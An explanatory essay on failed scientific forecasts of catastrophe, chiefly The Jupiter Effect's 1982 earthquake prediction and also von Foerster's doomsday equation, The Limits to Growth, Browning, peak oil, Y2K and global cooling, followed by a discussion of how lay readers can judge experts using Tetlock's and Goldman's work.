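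The 1982 gathering was rare because the outer planets move so slowly. Uranus takes 84 years to complete an orbit and Neptune 165, but together they add only about one part in 2,400 to the tide the planets raise on the Sun. Mercury's orbit is so oval that its tide swings between roughly 0.5 and 1.9 times Earth's every 88 days, a change more than ten times the combined tide of Saturn, Uranus and Neptune.

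The planets' tides add up just as much when the planets are on opposite sides of the Sun, because each tide stretches the Sun both towards the planet and away from it. Venus and Jupiter, which produce two-thirds of the total tide, line up with the Sun about every four months. If tides of this size caused solar storms, the storms would come about three times a year.

The tides are also tiny. In a letter in *Earthquake Information*, Kyle Cudworth (1981), an astronomer at Yerkes Observatory, put their height at about a millimetre, on a Sun 1.4 million kilometres across. Magnetic fields drive sunspots, and by Space Academy's figures even a weak sunspot's field holds about ten thousand times as much energy per unit volume as Jupiter's gravity does at the Sun.

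Astronomers had suggested a link between planets and sunspots in the mid-nineteenth century, because Jupiter goes round the Sun in 11.87 years and the sunspot cycle averages about 11.3. The match is poor, since two cycles of those lengths are completely out of step after just over a century. But researchers were still publishing on the idea when Gribbin and Plagemann took it up, and a 1972 paper in *Nature* had supported it.

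The theory that planetary tides influence sunspots had some support as a minority view in 1974 but soon lost most of it. In February 1975, Okal and Anderson concluded in *On the planetary theory of sunspots* that the apparent agreement between the two was an artefact of how earlier researchers had done the calculation. Two years later, Charles Smythe and John Eddy tested the theory on the Maunder Minimum, a period from 1645 to 1715 when sunspots almost disappeared. They calculated the planets' positions and found that the tides in those years were effectively the same as modern ones.

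### From the Sun to the San Andreas Fault

The later links were more plausible. Nobody doubted that an active Sun throws more charged particles at the Earth, where they brighten the auroras and disrupt radio. Winds do change the length of the day, by up to about a thousandth of a second over the seasons. It was, and remains, much less clear whether solar particles change the winds. In its first comment on the book, the Geophysical Institute allowed that sunspots might affect weather and the Earth's rotation, but judged the effects too subtle to cause sudden disasters. Later work fits that judgement. Mazzarella and Palumbo (1988), in *Earth's rotation and solar activity*, found an 11-year signal in the length of the day and linked it to the Sun.

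Some respectable evidence also connected the Earth's rotation with earthquakes. The Press' *New theory on earthquakes* (1971) reported that an American researcher named Whitten had plotted 70 years of the Chandler wobble, a slight wandering of the Earth's axis, against the energy that earthquakes released each year, and had seen an apparent relationship. Don Anderson (1974), in *Earthquakes and the Rotation of the Earth*, found a correlation between long-term changes in the length of the day and global earthquake activity. He traced the changes in day length partly to climate and ultimately to volcanic eruptions. Four months later, Anderson helped to refute the link between planets and sunspots.

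So the middle of the chain rested on real effects, but they were small and slow and showed up in worldwide averages over decades. The forecast required a sharp jolt to one fault in one year, and nobody had evidence for that.

The last step in The Jupiter Effect's argument was in seismology, a field in which its authors had not trained. The seismologist Bruce Bolt, of the University of California at Berkeley, reviewed the book for Physics Today in April 1975 and found elementary mistakes. The book confused the Earth's crust with the mantle beneath it. It also misdescribed elastic rebound, the process in which rock on either side of a fault springs back after being bent, as an overshoot past the unstrained position. But the weakest step, from planets to sunspots, was in astronomy, the subject of the authors' doctorates.

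### Checking the earthquake records

Bolt's main complaint was that *The Jupiter Effect* did little to check its ideas against observations. If a gathering of the planets sets off earthquakes, earlier gatherings should have done so too, and their dates were easy to work out. Bolt checked the years around three of them, in 1803, 1624 and 1445. California's records reach back to about 1800 and showed nothing special around 1803. The world catalogue lists one great earthquake for 1624, in the West Indies, against five for 1604. It lists one for 1445, in Japan, against four for 1448. Bolt also checked July 1959 and August 1972, when the Sun produced large flares that the book describes, and found no great earthquake anywhere in either month. The catalogues are thin before 1800, so the results for 1624 and 1445 are weak evidence. The flare months are better evidence because instruments were recording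 every great earthquake by then.

Gribbin replied in Physics Today that October. He had visited the mission of San Juan Bautista, near the fault, where records describe major tremors in the early 1800s. He admitted that this "proves nothing". Jean Meeus, a Belgian astronomer who became the book's most persistent critic, answered that big earthquakes happen somewhere every year, so anyone can find a few to suit a theory.

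Meeus also tested the shorter claim that earthquakes increase when the Sun is active. In Physics Today in June 1976 he compared sunspot numbers with the number of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more for each year from 1905 to 1964. The best straight line through the points was

E = 18.81 + 0.0188 N

where E is the number of earthquakes in a year and N the average sunspot number. That gives 19 earthquakes in a year with almost no sunspots and about 22 in a year with 150. The correlation was 0.129, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With 60 years of data, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in three. In 1944, a year of few sunspots, there were 31 big earthquakes, and in 1947, a year of very many, there were 25.

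Gribbin answered that these figures were irrelevant to the book. He and Plagemann claimed only that the San Andreas was so strained that even a small push might set off an earthquake, not that the Sun drove earthquakes in general. But if the fault was that close to slipping, the earthquake might come in any year, so this defence removes the reason for singling out 1982.

Records from northern China allowed a longer test. *Chinese Records on the Correlation of Heliocentric Planetary Alignments and Earthquake Activities* (Ip, 1976) summarized an article by a Chinese author, Shen. Since 780 BC there had been 15 or 16 gatherings of the planets and 125 recorded earthquakes of about magnitude 6. One earthquake, in 1624, coincided with a gathering. At that rate of earthquakes, chance would produce about 0.7 coincidences, so one is unsurprising. Ip called his material too sketchy for a detailed study,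 but it does not support the theory.

Science News' *'Jupiter Effect'* (1974) called the book's first reception "mixed". Charles Richter, who devised the earthquake scale, called the theory "pure astrology in disguise". In 1979 the Astronomical Society of the Pacific asked Meeus to look at the theory again because the public kept asking about it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planets and earthquakes*, he gave the complete chain of causes "a probability equal to zero".

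### 10 March 1982

The planets were closest together on 10 March 1982, but no great earthquake struck California that year. The Salina Journal's *As the World Turns* reported that people on the Brazilian coast rang an astronomy institute, fearing a flood, after national television mentioned that the tide might rise by 0.04 millimetres. Tens of thousands of Puerto Ricans went outside before dawn to watch the sky.

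Harvard's observatory took between 150 and 200 calls in a few days from people asking whether the world would end, according to The Harvard Crimson. Los Angeles residents called the Griffith Observatory, Gramling (2015) recalls in *Conjunction injunction*. The Arizona State University planetarium planned an "End of the World" party. Some people took the date more seriously. Space Academy reports that a sect in Perth, Western Australia, urged its members to get guns and food and head for the hills, so that they could return and rebuild the city. A workman at an Australian solar observatory had sold many of his possessions the week before.

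The Jupiter Effect's forecast of an earthquake in 1982 failed. It was too definite to count as a scenario, and the warning can't have prevented the earthquake, because no warning can.

### How the authors responded

Gribbin began to retreat from the planetary theory in October 1975, more than six years before the supposed disaster. In a letter that month, he described the planets as the subject of a single chapter, included "for completeness", and based his argument mainly on the Sun's ordinary 11-year cycle. Adding 11 years to the previous peak gave 1979, he noted, so the planetary theory might be "unduly optimistic" in allowing three more years. The Sun did peak in 1979.

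In June 1980 Gribbin withdrew the theory in the magazine *Omni*. In July he wrote in *New Scientist* that he had been "too clever by half", and that with slightly different figures he could have predicted the eruption of Mount St Helens that May. In January 1982 Governale (1982) told readers of a student newspaper in Oregon that the Jupiter Effect "has been cancelled until further notice". A month later Gribbin wrote to *The New York Times* that the 1979 peak in solar activity proved that planets do not dominate the Sun's behaviour and removed "the basis of our original forecast", according to United Press International's *Impending cosmic 'doom' creating varying reactions* (1982).

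In April 1982, weeks after the predicted date had passed, Gribbin and Plagemann published *The Jupiter Effect Reconsidered*. According to its blurb, as listed on PaperBackSwap, the expected activity had come in 1980, with Mount St Helens and earthquakes in California and elsewhere, and the forecast had been two years off. This explanation changes nearly everything in the forecast. Mount St Helens is a volcano in Washington State, some 900 kilometres north of San Francisco and nowhere near the San Andreas Fault. The planets had not gathered in 1980, so the original cause was missing as well. Gribbin now describes the sequel as an account of what had gone wrong and what had been right, and says it "sank like a stone".

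When BackStory asked John Gribbin whether he had gone beyond what he knew because he was writing a book, he answered, "Yes, definitely." He said that after the first publisher's criticism, he and Plagemann made the book a little more sensational. Their mistake, he said, was pointing to Los Angeles and "trying to be too precise about the date". They could have said only that earthquakes were more likely between 1980 and 1984 than between 1976 and 1980. He thinks that would have been right, "and nobody would have bought the book". In *The Little Book of Science* (1999), he wrote that he was sorry he had ever had anything to do with the theory.

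Gribbin is too generous to the vaguer version, because a claim that one five-year period will have more earthquakes than the one before has about an even chance of coming true whatever the Sun does. Worldwide, there were fewer earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s, though California was more active. Gribbin also maintains that he and Plagemann were sincere, and that the measures they hoped to frighten people into taking, such as stronger buildings, were worthwhile anyway.

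### How widely the book sold

*The Jupiter Effect* was probably not a best-seller, though writers often call it one and the Geophysical Institute described it as "undoubtedly a financial success" without giving figures. Gribbin says he has earned about $3,000 from it since 1974. If he is right, and the authors split a typical 10% royalty on the $7.95 American hardback, each made about 40 cents a copy and $3,000 would mean around 7,500 copies. Authors earn much less on paperbacks, so the true total could have run to tens of thousands. That is a respectable sale for a first book but far below that of *The Population Bomb*.

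The forecast reached many more people than *The Jupiter Effect* did. Hal Lindsey's *The 1980s: Countdown to Armageddon* (1980), which cited it, spent 20 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list. It came out in the same year as Gribbin's retraction and must have reached many more people than the retraction did. The London Planetarium put the Jupiter Effect into its daily show, which drew more than 8,000 people in one week of 1979, according to Papers Past's *'Jupiter Effect' might shake us in 1982*. John Ebdon, the planetarium's director, told the newspaper that if the Earth's spin received a jolt "all hell could break loose" where the crust was under strain. Some of his audience were badly frightened, and one woman rang to blame him for making her baby incontinent. Ebdon complained that many people had not heard the words "may" and "possibly".

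## Which other forecasts belong on the list, and which do not?

Critics who list scientists' failed forecasts usually include more than *The Population Bomb* and *The Jupiter Effect*. Seven other cases come up often, including one whose predicted date was 13 November 2026. Few of the seven failed as plainly as those two books.

### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

The November date comes from *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

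Ehrlich's doubling times assumed that a population grows at a fixed rate. Biologists often assume instead that the rate falls as numbers rise, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different. People talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive, and its growth rate would then rise with its size. They fitted a curve based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

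N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960, with 67 years to go, a doubling would take about 33 years. The next would take 17 and the one after that 8, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of 2026.

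The curve matched the estimates to within about 7%. The three people behind it were confident enough to write that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years and that they could do so to within about ten. The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

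The real populations below are World Bank figures from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the formula's population figures were too low. *Science* was still publishing follow-ups in 1987, when one was headlined "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. The formula's figures rose above the real population around 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula started to become less accurate at about that time.

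The idea behind the formula failed well before its totals did. In 1993 the formula gave 5.5 billion people, very close to the real 5.6 billion, but it also required the population to be growing by 2.9% a year. The real rate was about 1.6% and had been falling since the 1960s. The totals still agreed only because the real population had started out above the formula's, and the formula's was catching up. A conventional United Nations projection from 1958 put the population in 2000 at about 6.3 billion, which was closer to the real figure than the formula's 6.9 billion.

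In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) refitted the data and found that von Foerster's hyperbolic growth described only the period from about 1700 to 2000, not two millennia. The new fit reached infinity in 2030. Because actual growth had already fallen below that curve, Yakovenko modified it and predicted that the population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The World Bank's figure for 2025 was 8.22 billion, and the population was growing by about 75 million a year, so it probably passed the predicted peak within months. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* gives the current population as around 8.3 billion.

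Von Foerster's paper is best classed as a scenario. Its subtitle contains the "if", and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the paper came out that he did not really believe in an infinite population. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and calls it tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster wanted a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding births level with deaths, which he thought meant cutting the birth rate by about half. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. There is no sign that couples had fewer children because of his warning, so it was not self-defeating. Critics are right, though, that the line about predicting doomsday to within ten years has no "if".

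### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 a team of systems modellers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, which reported the results of a computer model of the world economy. Dennis Meadows directed the project, and Donella Meadows, who had trained as a biophysicist, was the book's lead author. Their model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. For example, more food lets the population grow, while more industry causes pollution, which reduces the harvest.

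The team ran the model many times with different assumptions. In the "standard run", nobody changes course, industry uses up the resources it depends on, and output and then population collapse during the twenty-first century. In another run, population stops growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1985. That avoids the collapse, although resource shortages eventually wear down the stable economy that follows. Resilience's *The Limits to Growth at 50* (2022) accurately describes the runs as scenarios. But the team also concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would hit its limits within a hundred years, by 2072.

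Many people remember a different claim, that oil would run out by 1992 or 2000. The French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici, in his review *The limits to growth*, traces the later date to a table showing that known oil reserves would last about 30 years at the 1970 rate of use. The earlier date comes from the same table, which also allowed for rising use. If a reserve would last s years at today's rate and use grows by a fraction r each year, it lasts

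ln(1 + r × s) / r years.

Oil reserves that would last 30 years at constant consumption last about 20 years if consumption grows 3.9% a year. The table in *The Limits to Growth* also showed that reserves five times as large would last about 50 years. Critics who quote only the 20-year figure present an illustration of compound growth as a forecast.

Later researchers compared the runs with real data. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) sums up such studies as supporting the key features of the model. The best known is by the Australian physicist Graham Turner, who found in 2008 that thirty years of data followed the standard run more closely than two runs with more hopeful outcomes. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, found the closest match with two other runs, one assuming twice the resources and the other rapid technical progress.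 These comparisons support the forecast of collapse less than they seem to, because almost every run shows growth until the early twenty-first century. Data from before then can confirm the growth but provide little evidence about the collapse. Two of the runs that fit best also differ in how bad the downturn will be.

### Browning's earthquake

Iben Browning was a New Mexico business consultant and self-taught climatologist with a doctorate in zoology. He gave even odds of a large earthquake within a couple of days of 3 December 1990 at New Madrid, Missouri, where a series of great earthquakes had struck in the winter of 1811–12. He reasoned that the Sun and Moon would raise unusually strong tides that day, which might set off a fault that was ready to slip.

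Browning's idea that tides could trigger an earthquake was more plausible than the Jupiter Effect. The Moon's tide moves solid ground by tens of centimetres, whereas the planets raise a tide of about a millimetre on the Sun, and seismologists have since found that tides slightly affect when some earthquakes start. But tides nearly as strong as the one he relied on occur several times a year. An earthquake of the size he described strikes the region perhaps once a century at most, so the chance of one in an ordinary five-day window is about one in seven thousand. Browning put the chance at one in two, with no evidence that tides have nearly so large an effect.

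In 1993 the US Geological Survey published a study of the affair by William Spence and three other seismologists. Supporters had credited Browning with predicting the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. An expert panel found that he had made only a general remark beforehand that earthquakes and eruptions were likely around the world at that time. But the panel did not report until October 1990, when the forecast had already been spreading for months. David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, had publicly taken it seriously, and a moderate earthquake had shaken the area in September. Schools in several states closed for the predicted days, and television crews filled New Madrid, a town of about 3,000 people, but the predicted earthquake did not happen. Most seismologists had thought the claim too weak to be worth answering, which left Stewart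 as the expert reporters could quote.

Browning gave even odds of an earthquake that week, so the lack of one is, alone, mild evidence against him. He still belongs among the failures, because he told the public to prepare for a particular disaster on a particular date, and his method had no record of success.

### Peak oil

Unlike Ehrlich and Browning, the geologists who warned about oil were writing about their own subject. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, forecast that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert, applied the method to the whole world in *Hubbert's Peak* (2001). The British geologist Colin Campbell had made a similar forecast in *The Coming Oil Crisis* (1997). Both expected production to peak within about a decade, followed by a severe economic crisis.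 Deffeyes later named Thanksgiving Day 2005 as the date of the peak, half in jest.

Hubbert's method can be written as

P / Q = r (1 − Q / U)

where P is the oil produced this year, Q all the oil produced so far, U all the oil that will ever be produced, and r a constant. If past values of P/Q fall along a straight line when plotted against Q, extending the line until it reaches zero gives U. Production peaks when half of U has gone. Deffeyes got a total of about two trillion barrels, and the world had used about one trillion by 2005. Von Foerster had also extended a straight line relating growth to size, except that his rose towards infinity.

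However, U depends on what people will pay for oil and what drillers know how to do, so it can change. Oil prices passed $100 a barrel in 2008, and American companies learned to get oil out of shale by drilling sideways and cracking the rock with water. American output, which had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008, was about 13 million by 2023, well above the 1970 peak. World crude production was about a tenth higher in 2018 than in 2005.

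Still, Deffeyes and Campbell were partly right. The International Energy Agency has dated the peak of conventional crude, meaning oil that flows from ordinary wells, to the late 2000s. The geologists understood the old fields well but made an economic error, underestimating the effect of high prices. Their forecast failed because the shortage didn't come, though an oil market crisis would have been a smaller disaster than the famines and earthquakes in the other cases.

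### The millennium bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might have treated the year as 1900. In *Time Bomb 2000* (1998), Ed Yourdon, a well-known software engineer, and his daughter Jennifer considered how a household would cope if electricity, banking, food or another service failed for a few days, a month, a year or ten years. These were scenarios, but their advice to prepare made sense only if readers took the longer ones seriously.

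Very little broke on 1 January 2000. Organizations around the world had by then spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, so the Y2K warnings are the most plausible example of a self-defeating forecast. Nobody disputes that people acted on the warnings, but there is disagreement about what would have happened if they hadn't.

Unusually for a forecast of disaster, the Y2K warnings can be checked against places that did little to prepare. Italy, South Korea and many small businesses did far less than the United States or Britain and fared almost as well. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued from such cases that it would have been cheaper to fix most systems after they failed. Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that did little depended less on computers and ran imported software that others had already corrected. Both arguments seem to have some force. The bug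 did harm where people missed it. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, a program got women's ages wrong, so the laboratory gave more than 150 of them too low an estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The repairs probably did prevent many faults of that kind, so the engineers' warnings about faulty software were partly self-defeating. But the warnings that daily life would collapse, with power or banks out for a month or more, were a false alarm, since nothing like that happened even where people had prepared least.

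### Lovelock and global cooling

James Lovelock was a British chemist known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help to keep the planet habitable. In January 2006 he wrote in *The Independent* that "billions of us will die" because of global warming before the end of the century, and that the few survivors would live in the Arctic. In 2012 he told MSNBC that he had been "alarmist", and pointed out that temperatures had risen little since 2000.

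James Lovelock's 2006 forecast that climate change would kill billions of people by 2100 is unresolved, though critics often count it as a failure. He later retracted it, saying the world had warmed less than expected, but the years since 2015 have been the warmest on record. A better reason to doubt the forecast is that it went far beyond what most climate scientists expected then or expect now.

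Global cooling is the weakest item on the critics' lists, because there was never a scientific consensus behind it. Average temperatures fell slightly between the 1940s and the 1970s, and in 1975 *Newsweek* ran an article, "The Cooling World", that warned of falling harvests. Critics now say that scientists once predicted an ice age and then switched to warming. In 2008 Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck reviewed the climate papers published from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 that predicted cooling, 44 that predicted warming and 20 that took neither side.

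Some scientists did worry about cooling. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that if the amount of dust and smoke in the air quadrupled, the Earth might cool by 3.5°C, enough to start an ice age. They were describing a scenario, and Schneider soon concluded that he had underestimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The closest thing to a dated forecast came from Kenneth Watt, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, who said in a 1970 speech that if present trends continued, the world would be eleven degrees colder by 2000. Even as a conditional forecast, this was wrong, because the world had cooled by only a few tenths of a degree over thirty years, and another thirty years of the same trend could not have produced eleven degrees.

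### Applying the rule

| Case | Author's field | Claim and date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Physics and engineering | Infinite population in 2026 if growth continues | 8.3 billion people | Scenario |
| The Limits to Growth, 1972 | Systems modelling | Collapse by 2072 if growth continues | Date still ahead | Scenario; its oil "forecast" is misreported |
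| Browning, 1990 | Zoology | Even odds of an earthquake around 3 December 1990 | No earthquake | Failed |
| Deffeyes and Campbell, 1997–2005 | Geology | World oil peak by about 2010, then crisis | Total output kept rising | Failed, partly right about ordinary wells |
| Yourdon, 1998 | Software engineering | Possible long breakdown of services in 2000 | Minor faults | Scenario; wider repairs partly self-defeating |
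| Lovelock, 2006 | Chemistry | Billions dead by 2100 | Withdrawn in 2012 | Unresolved |
| Global cooling, 1970s | Mostly journalists | An ice age, usually undated | The world warmed | Misreported |

A forecast belongs on the list if a credentialed author warned the public of a definite catastrophe by a date that has passed. Browning's clearly qualifies. Those of Deffeyes and Campbell qualify only if an oil crisis counts as a catastrophe. Von Foerster's does not, because it was conditional and appeared in a journal for scientists. Lovelock's forecast and *The Limits to Growth* do not qualify either, because their deadlines are decades away. Yourdon is excluded because he had no research degree or scientific post, although he had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a long career in computing, and knew his subject better than Browning knew earthquakes. Excluding him is a drawback of a fixed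 rule, but an exception for him would invite exceptions for others.

The rule also adds two failures that critics often leave out: Watt and William Paddock, the plant pathologist who predicted famine for 1975. With Ehrlich, and with John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann, who wrote *The Jupiter Effect*, that makes five clear failures and one doubtful one. The great majority of the roughly 280 dated predictions that Shendruk collected do not qualify, since most of them predict destruction by God.

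The same rule must also include forecasts that came true, which critics have no reason to look for. In 1975 Dwight Crandell, Donal Mullineaux and Meyer Rubin, of the US Geological Survey, wrote in *Science* that Mount St Helens would probably erupt within a hundred years, and possibly before 2000. Crandell and Mullineaux repeated the warning in a 1978 government report on the volcano's hazards, which their agency passed to officials in Washington State. The volcano erupted in May 1980, killing 57 people. Gribbin and Plagemann later attributed the eruption to the Jupiter Effect.

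## Why did lay readers believe these authors, and what could they have checked?

Readers of *The Population Bomb* and *The Jupiter Effect* could not check the forecasts against events that were still years away. They had to judge the authors instead, and most of what they knew about them came from publishers and television.

### How the forecasts reached the public

No major newspaper reviewed *The Population Bomb* for four months, according to Smithsonian magazine, and *The New York Times* gave it one paragraph almost a year after publication. Ehrlich promoted it himself at scores of events, perhaps hundreds. In February 1970 he appeared on *The Tonight Show*, NBC's late-night talk programme. Its host, Johnny Carson, worried that professors would be dull, but Ehrlich was affable, witty and blunt, and thousands of viewers wrote in. Carson invited him back in April, just before the first Earth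 Day, and Ehrlich talked for more than an hour to an audience of tens of millions.

Demand for the book was rising before Ehrlich met Carson, who usually gets the credit for its success. Ballantine printed it three times in 1968 and seven times in 1969, with a new batch every month from September 1969. The Conversation counts 20 reprints by 1971. Its figure of two million copies sold may be low, since Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026) gives three million. Ehrlich went back to Carson's show about 20 times, and according to Stanford's *Q&A* he has appeared in more than 1,000 news and television segments.

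The publisher also gave the book a more dramatic title. Paul and Anne Ehrlich wanted to call it *Population, Resources, and Environment*, but their publisher and David Brower of the Sierra Club found that ponderous. They borrowed "The Population Bomb" from a pamphlet that businessman Hugh Moore's fund had been handing out since 1954. The fund had distributed more than two million copies, so many Americans already knew the phrase. The paperback cost 95 cents, and its blurb introduced Ehrlich as "a qualified scientist".

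According to the cover of the 1970 printing, four people would die of starvation in the time it took to read its 17-word sentence. Readers could have checked that against the book, where Ehrlich put starvation deaths at 3.5 million or more a year, which is one every nine seconds. At that rate, four deaths would take 36 seconds, but the sentence takes about five seconds to read.

*The Jupiter Effect* had less publicity, but it had a foreword by the famous writer Isaac Asimov. Author Wars' *Foreword (The Jupiter Effect)* lists the 1974 foreword in both the hardback and a paperback that cost $1.95, a quarter of the hardback's price. Asimov had a doctorate in chemistry and explained science to more Americans than almost anyone else then writing. Readers could see from the foreword that an intelligent man thought the idea worth considering, but a chemist knew no more than the book's two astronomers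 about when a fault would slip.

### Why confident forecasters persuade

Carson chose Ehrlich because he was good on television, and television guests are not a random sample of experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured the difference in a study described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the mid-1980s, he collected about 82,000 forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For a typical question, the expert gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

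On average, the experts did little better than if they had given each of the three possible answers an equal chance. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they considered nearly certain did not. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate. Such a rule would also have beaten Ehrlich's forecast in 1968, because the world's death rate had been falling for decades and kept falling.

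Tetlock found that how experts reasoned mattered more to their accuracy than their politics or qualifications. In the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, "foxes", who know many small things and change their minds more readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and explain everything by it. Journalists, however, preferred the hedgehogs, and the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Ehrlich looks like a hedgehog. A model letter in his book, addressed to the president of NBC, attributed pollution, the troubles of the cities and the Vietnam War ultimately to overpopulation.

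Tetlock studied forecasts about politics, not harvests, and his result is an average, so a famous expert may still be right. His study also doesn't explain why audiences don't notice that the experts they see most often are less reliable.

Lay readers believed these authors partly because people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) showed volunteers two invented financial advisers' estimates of the chances that various shares would rise. One adviser's estimates roughly matched how often the shares rose, while the other's were more extreme than the results justified. Most volunteers preferred the second adviser and thought that person knew more.

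People trust overconfident speakers less when they can see the mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked volunteers to act as jurors. The jurors believed a witness who was sure of everything more than one who was unsure about a detail. Once they learned that the detail was wrong, they trusted the unsure witness more. Nobody watching television in 1970 could know yet that a forecast about 1980 was wrong, so Ehrlich's certainty didn't immediately hurt his credibility.

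Experts can sometimes persuade people better by admitting doubt. Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala (2010) gave people a favourable restaurant review and varied who had written it and how sure the writer was. A professional critic was more persuasive when sounding a little unsure, because readers did not expect it and paid closer attention, while an amateur was more persuasive when sounding certain. A more cautious Ehrlich might therefore have convinced his listeners, but he might have had fewer of them, since forecasts that admit uncertainty tend to get less attention.

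### Goldman's five tests

People who can't judge a subject for themselves may still be able to judge those who claim to know it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought it could be better than that, and he listed five kinds of evidence:

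- the arguments that the experts give, including their replies to each other;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- what qualified people think of their expertise, which includes their credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman offered these tests 33 years after *The Population Bomb*, but they need only common sense and a library, so a reader in 1968 or 1974 could have used them.

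### The arguments

Goldman admits that a novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. But a novice can watch a debate, and if one expert answers every objection while the other never replies, that is some evidence that the first knows more. The evidence is weak, because trained debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer smoothly.

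To his credit, Ehrlich described the optimists' case, named some of them and explained why he doubted them. But an attentive reader could have noticed two problems without knowing anything about farming. On a single page he cited one estimate that five million Indian children died of malnutrition each year and another that 3.5 million people would starve worldwide that year. The two estimates may have counted different things, and Ehrlich did warn that the number was open to debate, but he did not reconcile them. He also expressed doubts about how bad the famines would be, which did not match the certainty of his first page.

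He also dismissed opposing views without answering them. He wrote that "no responsible person" thought American food exports could save the world from famine, which defines anyone who disagreed as irresponsible. He remarked that he had met nobody who expected India to feed itself by 1971, but that describes only the people he had met.

Gribbin and Plagemann did worse. Even without understanding tides on the Sun, any reader of *The Jupiter Effect* could have asked what happened when the planets last gathered, around 1803, and the book offered little answer. Bruce Bolt, the Berkeley seismologist, pointed out in Physics Today (1975) that many researchers had already looked for regular patterns in earthquakes and generally found nothing statistically significant. The book did not refer to their work. Few readers could have known that this research existed, so most could not have noticed the omission.

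### Agreement among other experts

Counting experts is harder than it looks, because some of them may be repeating each other. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that a famine is coming, and let X and Y stand for two experts each forecasting one. The evidence from both together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

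The first bracket measures how much more likely X is to forecast a famine if one is coming than if one is not. The second measures the same for Y, given that X has already forecast one. If Y would repeat X's forecast whether or not it was true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's forecast adds no evidence.

Suppose a reader gives a famine a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks each expert is twice as likely to forecast a famine when one is coming as when one is not. One forecast raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Three independent forecasts raise them to 8 to 4, or 67%. If the second and third experts only repeat the first, the chance stays at 33%, however many others do the same.

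In *The Population Bomb*, for example, Ehrlich thanked three Stanford biologists, Richard Holm, Peter Raven and John Thomas, and admitted that he had "shamelessly pirated their ideas". He added that they had been kind enough to endorse the book. Their endorsement was no doubt sincere, but it was not independent support, because the ideas were their own.

Experts outside Stanford were divided. When the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, warned in late 1968 that millions would starve, perhaps within ten years, *Time*'s *A State of Siege* (1968) reported that many demographers and agronomists agreed with him. Emil Mrak, who ran the University of California's agricultural campus at Davis, told the magazine he had been saying so for years. The geochemist Harrison Brown did not disagree either. *Time* thought Snow was right to raise the alarm.

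The same article quoted Addeke Boerma, the head of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. He thought new varieties of grain would keep the world from mass famine, saw "no symptoms of a long-term decline" in food per person, and expected rich countries to have trouble with surpluses. Ehrlich had used figures from Boerma's agency to argue that food was running short.

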